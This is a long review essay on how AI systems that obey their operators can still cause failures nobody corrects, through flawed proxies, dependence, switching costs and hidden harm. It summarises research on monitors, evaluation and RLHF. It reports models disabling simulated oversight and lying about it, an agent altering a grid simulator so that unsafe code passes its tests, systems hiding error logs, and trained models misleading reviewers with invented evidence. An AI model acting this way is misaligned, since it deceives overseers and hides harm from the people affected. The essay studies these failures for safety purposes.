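# Uncorrectable AI failures that arise without any resistance from the AI system

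## What correcting an AI system requires, and how it can fail without resistance

A central concern of AI safety is loss of control, in which people cannot stop or change an AI system that is doing harm. Most writers have pictured a system that works against its operators by deceiving them, evading shutdown or copying itself to other machines. But people can also lose control of a system that obeys them. It may pursue a flawed measure of what people want and do harm for years because nobody orders it to stop, even though it would comply. People may not notice the harm, or they may have forgotten how to manage without the system. Replacing it may cost more than anyone will pay, or the people who run it may benefit from keeping it.

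Crime-forecasting software is an example of a flawed system that stays in use without doing anything to resist removal. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, argues that the programs used in the United States are biased against people of colour and that police departments keep them anyway. A department has crime targets and a limited budget, and the software is cheap, while hiring people to think through questions of fairness is expensive. A chief who sees the problem and drops the software risks a rise in reported crime and a setback to his or her career.

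This example may not be a failure. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked in a comment on the essay whether people who could weigh the long-term effects would prefer more crime, higher costs and purely human bias to less crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm. Clarke granted that the algorithm might sometimes be the better choice, but added that one would also have to consider the chance that it becomes entrenched or sets a precedent. Neither had figures for the harm. The example shows how a harmful system could survive, but not whether this one does more harm than the policing it replaced.

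### The basic terms

In this example, reported crime is a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Developers train or tell a system to maximise the proxy. Proxies can diverge from goals even without AI. Clarke cites CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and whose numbers influence promotion and pay. Clarke says that in one year reported crime in New York was down 80 per cent, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40 per cent.

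An AI system is compliant if it accepts shutdown, retraining and replacement and does not act to prevent them. Resistance is any action by an AI system that serves to prevent its own correction. Researchers have produced simple forms of resistance in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence published in February 2026, describes models that disabled simulated oversight mechanisms after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". When confronted, the models made false statements about their actions.

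A failure is uncorrectable when correcting it is impossible, or so costly that nobody who could do it will. This wording follows the same report, which defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible".

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) first divides loss-of-control emergencies by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If it is extremely costly, people need a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. If it is impossible, a plan for afterwards is of no use, and the only worthwhile preparation is to strengthen infrastructure and institutions beforehand so that regaining control would be possible, though still costly.

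If an AI system is compliant, only outside circumstances can make stopping it impossible, for instance because nobody alive can still do the work, or because the damage is of a kind that no one can undo. In all other cases it can be stopped, but whether the consequences are bearable depends on who has to bear them. A national government could bear a year of disrupted hospital records, but the manager of one hospital could not, so if the manager makes the decision, the system stays in use. Clarke imagines new research claiming that using electricity would make the distant future worse. Clarke expects that people would study changes to the grid and try to refute the research, but would probably not give electricity up, even though every power station has an off switch.

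Applying the phrase to AI systems that obey stretches its meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* restricts its discussion, in a footnote, to systems that actively undermine control. However, Gruetzemacher has already extended the phrase this way, and counts among the "extremely costly" cases a society that has depended on AI systems for so long that it has lost essential skills or cannot agree to turn the systems off.

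### Correction as a loop

Correcting an AI system takes four steps: people notice a harm, decide to act, change or remove the system, and repair the damage. After acting, they have to check whether the harm has stopped, so the steps form a loop.

Engineers in safety-critical industries have worked with such loops for decades. One of their methods, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as failures of control, and STPA is the hazard analysis that goes with it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies both to AI. In its basic case, a human controller, such as the staff of a company that provides an AI service, supervises a process that contains an AI system. Sensors give the controller information about the process. The controller also has a process model, which is an understanding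 of how the process works, and a control algorithm, which is the rule for choosing a command. Actuators carry out the command, which might be to give the AI system new instructions, retrain it, add safeguards or shut it down in an emergency. Delays can occur in any of these channels.

Noticing a problem depends on the sensors and on the process model, and either can fail while the other works. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe a bus company that reviews its routes using data from its timetable app. Elderly passengers seldom use the app, so the company cuts routes they need and sees no problem in its data. In this case the sensor is at fault. The process model is at fault in one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, where operators believe that a system pursues one objective, but training has rewarded a slightly different one and no test separates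 the two.

Deciding corresponds to the control algorithm, and acting to the actuators. STPA lists four ways a command can go wrong: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it isn't needed, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues illustrate these with an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags bomb plots. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged messages, and compare the flags with threats they learn of from other sources. Even when the sensing is good, staff who rely on the agent may see its errors but keep using its output when they should change the system. They may also take it offline, wrongly conclude that it is safe, and put it back into use.

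None of these components repairs harm already done. A control loop brings a process back within safe limits, but it doesn't compensate anyone for what happened outside them. Emergency planning does include repair. Gruetzemacher's sequence runs from detection and verification to response and then recovery, much like the standard procedure for computer security incidents. Without recovery, a city could switch off a faulty benefits system and count the matter as corrected while the families it wrongly cut off were still in debt.

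The four routes to uncorrectable failure enter the loop at different points.

| Route | Step that fails first | Part of the control loop | What happens while the system obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden harm | Notice | Sensors, process model | The proxy improves and the harm lies outside it |
| Dependence | Act | Actuators | The off switch works, but people lack the skill, staff or will to do without the system |
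| Switching cost | Decide | Control algorithm, delays | The one-off cost of removing the system and installing something else looks larger than the harm |
| Gain to those in charge | Decide | Control algorithm | The people with authority to stop the system would lose by stopping it |

The table's rows are less distinct than they look. Barrett and colleagues treat dependence as a failure to decide, in which controllers know that a command is necessary but are unwilling to give it. Their category covers a firm's revenue, essential services that would stop, investors who resist limits, and managers who have staked their reputations on a project. These are better kept separate because their remedies differ. For example, training helps hospital staff who have forgotten how to work by hand, but it doesn't change the incentives of an owner who profits from the harm.

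Every route to failure makes repair harder, mostly because time is lost. Damage accumulates during the detection lag, which is the time between the start of a harm and its recognition by someone able to act. A long lag also gives people time to become dependent on the system, so by the time they notice the harm, they may be unable to act.

The engineering model has a gap because Barrett and colleagues examine only a single loop and leave out the managers and regulators above it. When the operator gains from a harmful system, correction has to come from those managers and regulators. Each level has its own sensors, and the people there have their own understanding of events and their own reasons to delay.

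### Where the idea came from

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, warned in the journal *Science* about machines that act too fast for people to interrupt. He argued that if operators cannot gather the information they need and step in before the action is complete, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. Such a machine can do damage without resisting anyone, because it acts faster than its operators can respond.

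The modern version of the argument applies to a whole society rather than a single fast machine. In Part I of *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods, such as persuading a voter, but badly for goals such as helping that voter find out which candidate would bring about the society they want. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crimes this way than to prevent crime, and easier to improve reported life satisfaction than to help someone live well. Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal because it searches enormous numbers of strategies for whatever scores best.

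People then build proxies for what they care about and use AI systems to optimize them. This works for a while, but eventually improving the proxies no longer serves their original purposes. Companies' profits at first reflect the value they deliver to consumers, but later come mostly from manipulation, theft and regulatory capture. Investors who want to use their money for good end up with advisers who only convince them that they have had an effect. Law enforcement reduces complaints by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints, and lawmakers write legislation to appear to solve problems.

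In Christiano's scenario, people at first recognise these problems and patch them with better proxies and new restrictions. As the world grows more complex, the patching becomes too hard for human reasoning, so it is also done by trial and error that optimises for something easy to measure. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a time, and informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano expects that there may be no single moment when there is a consensus that things have failed. Part II of the essay describes a different failure, in which AI systems that seek influence lead to a sudden breakdown.

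Christiano's own comments qualify the common reading of Part I as a story of peaceful decline. Carl Shulman objected in a comment on the essay that its phrasing hid the end state, in which AI systems control military force. Christiano replied that he did not expect robot armies in the short term if specifying goals was the only problem. He thought developers could probably train systems to avoid outcomes that look bad on video, and that the trouble would lie in facts too complicated for any video to show. But he agreed that a takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps in about a year. He saw the obedient phase before the takeover as the last period in which people could still change course.

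Clarke saw a different gap in Part I. AI systems do not directly cause human extinction in the story, so it needs lock-in to count as an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or influence over its future, and lock-in is a state that persists even though those in it would have chosen another at the start. Clarke proposes five mechanisms that could keep people from fixing the problem.

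1. Short-term incentives and collective action: each company or government does better for now by using the systems, and those that abstain lose ground to those that do not.
2. Regulatory capture: influential people who profit from the systems fight restrictions on them. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying the US government as regulators tried to rein it in in 2019.
3. Genuine ambiguity: the measured results look good, and critics can offer only a vague sense that the world is worse than it could be.
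4. Dependency and deskilling: society cannot run without the systems, and the schools that would train human replacements have closed.
5. Opposition to taking back influence: attempts at a fix meet obstacles that come from the AI systems themselves.

The first two correspond to the gains of those in charge, the third to hidden harm, and the fourth to dependence and switching cost. Clarke relies on the last two mechanisms to explain why a delay would become permanent, and Shah likewise wrote that dependency and opposition were his main reasons for expecting lock-in. Because the fifth mechanism partly involves resistance, anyone who argues for lasting failure without resistance has to rely more on dependence than Clarke did.

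### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising real oversight although no AI system works against it. This distinction now organises much of the discussion. Passive loss of control can occur because people have delegated important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to supervise, or because they trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. The report links this to research on automation bias, which is complacent reliance on automated recommendations, and to competition, which can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. The rest of its discussion covers active loss of control, which it says has drawn more attention from researchers.

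Passive loss of control and uncorrectable failure overlap, but either can occur alone. A police chief who studies the department's forecasting software every week is overseeing it, but may still find it too costly to remove. An office that never checks its scheduling program has passively lost control of it, but could replace it within days of a complaint.

Some definitions of loss of control exclude failures in which the AI system doesn't resist. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read strictly, that never happens with a compliant system. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. By their definition, a public that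 wants fair policing and cannot get it has lost some control, even though the software follows its instructions. This definition fits the problem better, but it is so broad that it also covers a truck driver whose brakes fail and a parliament in deadlock. It therefore cannot separate failures that people could easily fix from those they could not, so failures must also be distinguished by how hard they are to correct.

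### When a side effect looks like resistance

Suppose a city asks an AI system to raise reported satisfaction with the police. The figures improve when fewer people complain, so the system makes complaining slow and tedious. But the city also relies on complaints to learn whether policing has got worse. The system has weakened its own overseers, yet it is not obvious whether it has resisted correction.

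Clarke's fifth mechanism includes failures both with and without resistance. In the first half, which continues the mechanism of genuine ambiguity, the systems are so good at raising the indicators that people become less and less likely to realise that anything is wrong. In the second half, the systems oppose attempts to shut them down or change their objectives, because this would lower their scores. Clarke's own borderline example is an AI police service with limited resources that minimises the number of complaints before the end of the day. It would not run advertisements to persuade the public that complaining is useless, because they would take more than a day to work, but it might well offer better protection to people who file no complaints.

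Only the first half belongs to failure without resistance. The distinction depends on whether the action raises the score directly or by preventing correction. Two changes to the imaginary city would reveal which. The city could commission an independent survey, so that suppressing complaints no longer hid anything. A system that suppresses complaints only because they count against its score would continue to do so. The city could then remove complaints from the score but still use them to decide whether to keep the system. If the suppression continued, it would be serving to prevent correction, which is resistance.

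Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control and escalating measures for adversarial loss of control, arguing that an adversary adapts to the response while an accident stops once people break the connections that sustain it. The complaint-suppressing system is an example of accidental loss of control. An independent survey is enough to expose the problem, provided the city keeps the results out of the system's score. Once the results count toward the score, the system will optimize them too.

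Over a longer time horizon, concealing bad news can become a form of resistance to correction. If the city scores a system over ten years, the system does better by staying in operation, because a replacement might let complaints rise. Concealing bad news then improves its score partly by keeping it in place. Clarke is therefore more optimistic about narrow, bounded services than about general systems that plan far ahead.

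Human patching can also lead to hidden harm. Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's essay, imagined a system that lowers the reported crime rate by making the crime report form longer. People quickly notice and patch the system, and after many such rounds it arrives at a method they do not notice. The system remains compliant and does not react to the patching. The harm is hidden because people have filtered out every trick they could see. Hobson expected the danger to stay modest, because repeated failures would make people cautious about deployment and they could still switch the systems off.

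Christiano's remark that attempts at a fix are eventually "opposed by the collective optimization of millions of optimizers" is the hardest passage to classify as describing resistance or not. If an AI system that maximises profit starts a lobbying campaign against a law that would restrict it, the campaign is resistance, even if the system would shut down on command. If the company's owners start the same campaign to protect their income, the system is still compliant and the owners' interest is the obstacle. In a firm where the owners approve whatever strategy the system recommends, an outsider might be unable to tell whether the system or the owners started the campaign.

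## Why optimising a measure can hide the harm it does

People notice most faults because a measure they already watch gets worse. When a pump fails at a waterworks, for example, the pressure reading drops and an engineer goes to look. A system that optimises a flawed proxy improves the measure its operators watch, so their reports look better as the system gets better at its task, even if it is causing harm. The system would stop if the operators told it to, but they see no reason to do so.

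Long before AI, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026).

Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. A past correlation between a proxy and a goal does not show that the choice that maximises the proxy will also maximise the goal. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that this doesn't mean every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse. The outcome depends on the measure, the choices open to the system and the setting.

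### A budget of 100 hours

Suppose an AI system schedules a clinic's 100 hours of nursing time each week. It gives x hours to same-day appointments, which the clinic counts, and y hours to follow-up calls, which the clinic doesn't count. Each extra hour of either kind does some good, but less than the hour before, so let the value of each kind be the square root of its hours. The true value of the week is √x + √y, but the system's score is only √x. The last column of the table uses natural logarithms instead of square roots.

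| Hours (x / y) | Score, √x | True value, √x + √y | True value with logarithms, ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 7.82 |
| 60 / 40 | 7.75 | 14.07 | 7.78 |
| 75 / 25 | 8.66 | 13.66 | 7.54 |
| 90 / 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 | 6.80 |
| 100 / 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | no lower limit |

Moving from an even split to 100/0 raises the score by 41 per cent and cuts the true value by 29 per cent. Most of the loss comes late. Moving the first forty hours out of follow-up lowers the true value by 1.49 units, while moving the last ten lowers it by 2.65 and adds only 0.51 to the score. Even a manager who asked patients how they were doing at 60/40 would find the score up by about 10 per cent and the true value down by half a per cent, too small a loss to notice.

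Square roots limit the loss, because follow-up can't fall below zero hours and the clinic keeps the full value of its appointments. With logarithms, each halving of y subtracts 0.69 units, however little is left, so the true value falls without limit as y approaches zero, while the score can never exceed 4.61. A logarithm is the better fit when people cannot do without the thing being valued, as with drinking water, and a square root when they would only miss it. The worst possible harm therefore depends on what the designers left out, which the score doesn't measure.

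In the clinic, the two goods compete for the same hours. When goods don't compete, optimising a proxy may only waste effort. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) models picking the highest scorer from many candidates, where each score is true quality plus independent noise. A fixed share of the gain in score is then a real gain in quality, and that share is half if the noise varies as much as quality does. Quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score.

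That mild result depends on extreme errors being rare. As they become more common relative to extreme quality, more of the top scores are due to error, until selecting by score achieves nothing. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a "strong Goodhart" regime past that point, in which further optimisation lowers the true outcome. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a decline of this kind in 2023 when they optimised language models against a proxy for human judgement. The proxy score kept rising while the true score peaked and then fell. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the "true" score came from a second, fixed model that stood in for human raters. The result therefore applies to real people only by inference.

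### When an incomplete measure is certain to do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when a loss like the clinic's is bound to happen. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can name only J of them (J < L) to a robot, their word for any AI agent. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot changes the world step by step from its current state until the proxy has reached its maximum or is rising without limit.

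Their first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute the person didn't name ends at its lowest possible value. If an unnamed attribute were still above that value, the robot could trade some of it for a little more of a named one. This may be harmless if the lowest possible value is tolerable.

Under the main theorem, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value down to or below any chosen level, however low, if at least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever algorithm the robot uses. It is guaranteed if and only if, for every level of true value, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, given some technical conditions on how values and costs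 add up. The clinic with logarithms meets the theorem's conditions. With square roots, the clinic avoids the worst losses because follow-up cannot fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, as in the square-root example but with four goods instead of two. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, the total is 16. As the system shifts attention evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity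 and well-being reach zero. While the total was rising, the company would have gathered sound evidence that optimising the proxy improved its service, and that evidence would have misled it once the total began to fall.

### What updating the measure can do

Few people set an objective and never revisit it, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added regular reviews to their model. At each review, the person looks at the state of the world and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off, and the robot obeys. With reviews, the collapse is no longer inevitable, and under certain conditions the person can guarantee steady improvement.

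The method is to include in the proxy the attributes for which one more unit of the limited resource would currently do the most good. When the clinic splits its hours 90/10 between appointments and follow-up, another hour of follow-up is worth three times as much as another hour of appointments. A manager who knew this would tell the system to count follow-up calls for a while, and the true value would rise back towards 14.14, as long as the system changed the split only slightly between reviews.

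The guarantee requires an efficient robot, one that never destroys anything except to raise its proxy. An inefficient robot might give up an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe order would be to switch it off at once. The person must also see all the attributes and know how much each is worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder the person from changing the proxy. A compliant system meets that last requirement by definition, but the others may still fail. If the clinic's manager sees only the number of appointments, weekly reviews are no better than annual ones, because every review shows that the plan is working. The danger is that reviews will stop, lag behind the system, or rely on the same figure the system is raising.

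Another remedy in the same model is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy does not name. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, and combined with regular updates, the process reaches the best possible state. But designers would have to protect many attributes that they failed to list when they wrote the proxy.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

One weakness of the theorem is that its proxies ignore some attributes completely. The reviewer Neth raised this in 2026 and suggested also studying proxies that respond to everything people care about, but more crudely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and found conditions under which even these can be catastrophic.

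Their simplest result concerns a world with a finite number of possible states, where developers accept a system if its values differ from people's in no more than a certain fraction of those states. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four settings. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, in which the trains collide, 0. The system agrees about the first three but rates the collision 1.0. It will pass a test that tolerates one disagreement in four, and a strong enough optimiser will then choose the collision. If people regard no state as perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrong state can let through a proxy of this kind. The result shows that a harmful proxy could pass, but not how often training would produce one. It also concerns unlimited optimisation, and Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit it, such as quantilizers, which select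 an action from the top few per cent instead of the best one.

Small errors in a proxy can also matter because they can reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either wait in a state that is useful only as a step towards a goal, or move on to collect a large reward and then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy even slightly rewards being in the useful state, the agent gets the best average score by staying there permanently. Similarly, a school system whose proxy gave pupils a little credit for time spent revising might keep them revising and never let them sit the exam.

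Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe when a very capable system pursues it. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, and they call an outcome catastrophic if it is much worse for people than going without the system's help. The bound is the approximate amount of information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list. The designer must list many because any particular one will probably turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they imagine terabytes of information per outcome and a list of millions or billions of outcomes.

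Those numbers rest on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome tells the system nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the system generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and they argue that the requirement is still enormous. Human preferences have far more pattern than this version assumes, and the researchers leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work. The bound is more useful as evidence that a safe fixed objective is hard to write than as an estimate of the difficulty.

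Marklund and colleagues' example of a power company comes closer to hidden harm. A coding agent maintains the software that runs the grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The company would see fewer outages and a clean test record while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grew. Engineers who discovered the trick could rule it out, and Marklund and colleagues grant that designers can usually patch any failure they have identified, but the problem is the number of failures they haven't identified. They also prove that a suitable proxy with limited optimisation does better than no system, even if the proxy conveys little about what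 people want. They suggest that systems keep learning preferences during use, which is similar to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's regular updates.

### Evaluators who see part of the work

Developers train most large language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two of the model's outputs and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is then trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Earlier theory assumed that the people saw everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models evaluators who see only observations, such as a log file, and judge the work by what they believe happened, so training rewards whatever looks best to them.

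In the theory, overestimation error is the amount by which work looks better than it is, and underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Lang and colleagues compare the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that training produces with one that really is best.

*Deceptive inflation* occurs when the trained policy has a larger average overestimation error than the best policy and looks better to the evaluators than the best policy does. In one example, a system has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The installation may fail, and the system can add a short command that discards error messages. An evaluator who finds no mention of CUDA in the log can't tell whether the system never tried to install it or failed and hid the errors. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she prefers the clean log to one full of errors, and the system learns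 to hide them.

*Overjustification* occurs when the policy reduces the underestimation error but does less real good than the best policy. For example, suppose the system has to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, and the installer prints nothing when it succeeds. A suspicious evaluator takes silence to mean that the system skipped the job, so the system learns to produce a long log that convinces her, though she would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser proving that last week's work was done, when fifteen minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

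"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if a policy looks best to evaluators but isn't, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Making evaluators more suspicious doesn't always help, because distrust of silent logs discourages hidden errors in the first example but encourages pointless logging in the second. The word "deceptive" doesn't imply that the system has a plan. It hides errors because evaluators rewarded clean logs, and it would still accept retraining.

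Lang and colleagues tested whether training could correct for what evaluators miss, using four versions of their examples and simulated evaluators whose beliefs the training method knew exactly. Ordinary training chose a wrong action every time. The corrected method chose the right one in three versions, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the version where it failed, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the system suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback can reveal how much the evaluator would mind the suppression. Outside a simulation, developers would also have to estimate what each evaluator believes. Small mistakes in those estimates are tolerable if the observations leave no such ambiguity, but where two different events look identical, someone has to look more closely. Lang and colleagues suggest combining partial checks that take little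 effort with some complete checks that take much more.

### Repairing only the visible faults

Engineers usually manage without perfect foresight because they can build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that training on human feedback makes it harder to see what goes wrong. He imagines a software executive who pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. The dashboard improves and customers notice little at first, but the product gets worse as undetected problems pile up.

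Developers can clear the dashboard by repairing faults or by hiding them, and only hiding them is bad. Suppose that the software has 100 faults and the dashboard shows 90. If the developers repair those 90, the dashboard shows zero and the 10 remaining faults are all invisible, but the customers are far better off. If they repair 50 and silence the messages from the other 40, the dashboard also shows zero, but 50 faults remain. Feedback training could do either, depending on whether it is easier for the system to remove a fault or to hide it. Wentworth accepts that training would fix some problems in the short term. He stresses that hiding requires neither intent nor great ability, since people systematically overlook some kinds of mistake and training on their judgements selects for those mistakes.

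Other harms stay hidden even though nobody has trained anything to hide them. Wentworth describes someone who asks a language model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works, and the plans spread around the world. Nobody thinks to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, though the model would have answered truthfully. His historical example is leaded petrol, which did make engines run more smoothly. Laboratory tests could not have exposed the damage, because it took decades of large-scale use to appear.

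Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since companies constantly reward hiding problems and civilisation survives. He replies that companies do hide problems, that the public often finds out only after a disaster, and that humanity has survived because twentieth-century technology could hardly have wiped it out. This answers the objection only for systems so powerful that people could not recover from the first visible disaster. For weaker systems, the record of ordinary organisations suggests that hidden faults are common and damaging, but that people eventually find many of them.

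He also treats trial and error as either working or failing, though most fields lie somewhere in between, with feedback that is slow or patchy but still useful. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) examines whether careful iteration on a moderately powerful AI that is more or less under control could make it fully corrigible (reliably open to correction). Its author still thinks that building a corrigible superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

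### More measures, and measures held back

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make this problem worse. He argued that people in organisations already optimise what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have trouble with such goals, and said he was describing machine learning as it exists.

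Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, gave a reason for what he called careful optimism. He suggested that what people value may itself be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and rich models of the world, in which case a system that joined many proxies to a good world model could represent it. He said he did not know whether this was true, and that the match might not hold as systems grew.

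A proxy that covers more activities can reduce the harm from leaving one out. If the clinic has ten activities instead of two, and each is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, an even split of the 100 hours is worth 31.6. A system that optimises nine of them and gives the tenth no hours lowers this to 30.0, a loss of 5 per cent, compared with 29 per cent when it ignored one activity out of two. If each activity is instead worth the logarithm of its hours, the loss grows without limit as the omitted activity's hours approach zero, even if the proxy covers ninety-nine activities out of a hundred. Using many proxies therefore protects people well against losing things they could partly do without, but gives them little protection if nobody listed something essential.

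The world model helps if people can use it to find what the measure leaves out. A scheduling system that can predict hospital readmissions could warn the clinic about neglected follow-up, but only if someone asks about readmissions or includes them in the score, because prediction alone doesn't tell the system which consequences matter. People must also be able to check the answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord with two AI advisers, one of whom warns that a strange powder will explode while the other says it lets people see from afar. The lord knows too little to tell which is right, and he would risk an explosion by mixing the powder to test it.

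Audits offer a different protection, as long as their results, like those of the independent police survey, stay out of the system's score. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) explains why, using the example of a search for a French speaker. Someone who asks people to translate a phrase and accepts the first who can has probably found a French speaker. But if a poster offers a million pounds to the first person who can say a particular sentence in French, the first passer-by looks it up with ChatGPT, and the test no longer identifies French speakers. Training a system on a test undermines the test in the same way.

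A reserved test is useful only to the extent that it separates sound systems from unsound ones. MacDermott grants that if 1 per cent of candidate systems are sound, and sound systems are twice as likely to pass as unsound ones, a pass raises the chance that a system is sound to about 2 per cent. For that chance to reach 50 per cent, sound systems would have to be 99 times as likely to pass. A test also becomes less informative if developers retrain every system that fails and test again until one passes, because they are then selecting for passing, and the test gradually becomes part of training.

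Keeping every good measure in reserve also has a drawback, because developers then have to train on the poorer ones. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial proxies for good behaviour, and that some are more useful in training than in reserve. The measures developers leave out of training determine what they can still measure afterwards. In the clinic, a manager might let the system optimise waiting times and patient ratings, and keep an independent count of readmissions to check its performance.

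The reserved measure must also have different blind spots from the measures used in training. If patients who receive no follow-up go to another hospital, both the clinic's ratings and its readmission count will miss them. AI developers could look for shared blind spots by training a system against one detector of bad behaviour and measuring how much worse the other detectors become at catching the bad behaviour that remains.

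## How often people approve work that only looks good

Lang and colleagues proved that training can reward a system for hiding its errors, but they tested this on simulated evaluators. Real reviewers can reread a passage, run a program or ask a colleague. How much harm stays hidden in practice depends on how often people approve bad work despite these checks, and on whether they do so more often when the system has been trained on their approval.

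### Reviewers with a few minutes each

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both with about 150 hours of human reviewing. They trained small language models with RLHF and showed reviewers output from before and after training, without telling them which was which.

In a reading task, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the passage and the model's choice, with an argument for it. In a programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues already knew the right answers, because several people had settled each reading question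 without a time limit, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests.

The table shows the results of three training runs as percentages, before and after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Training run | What earned the reward | Reviewers' judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised | Predicted verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
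| Reading, general | Predicted preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests for the problem | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's output after it was trained, though the output was correct only slightly more often. Guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time, and after the specialised training the reviewers were wrong more often than that. They had not become careless, since they used their full three minutes in the reading task both before and after the training, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

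The training had removed the clues that reviewers relied on. Before training, the reading model's argument sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, its arguments supported one answer throughout and included more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. The programming model's code became harder to follow, so reviewers relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained version's program for the same problem had passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests.

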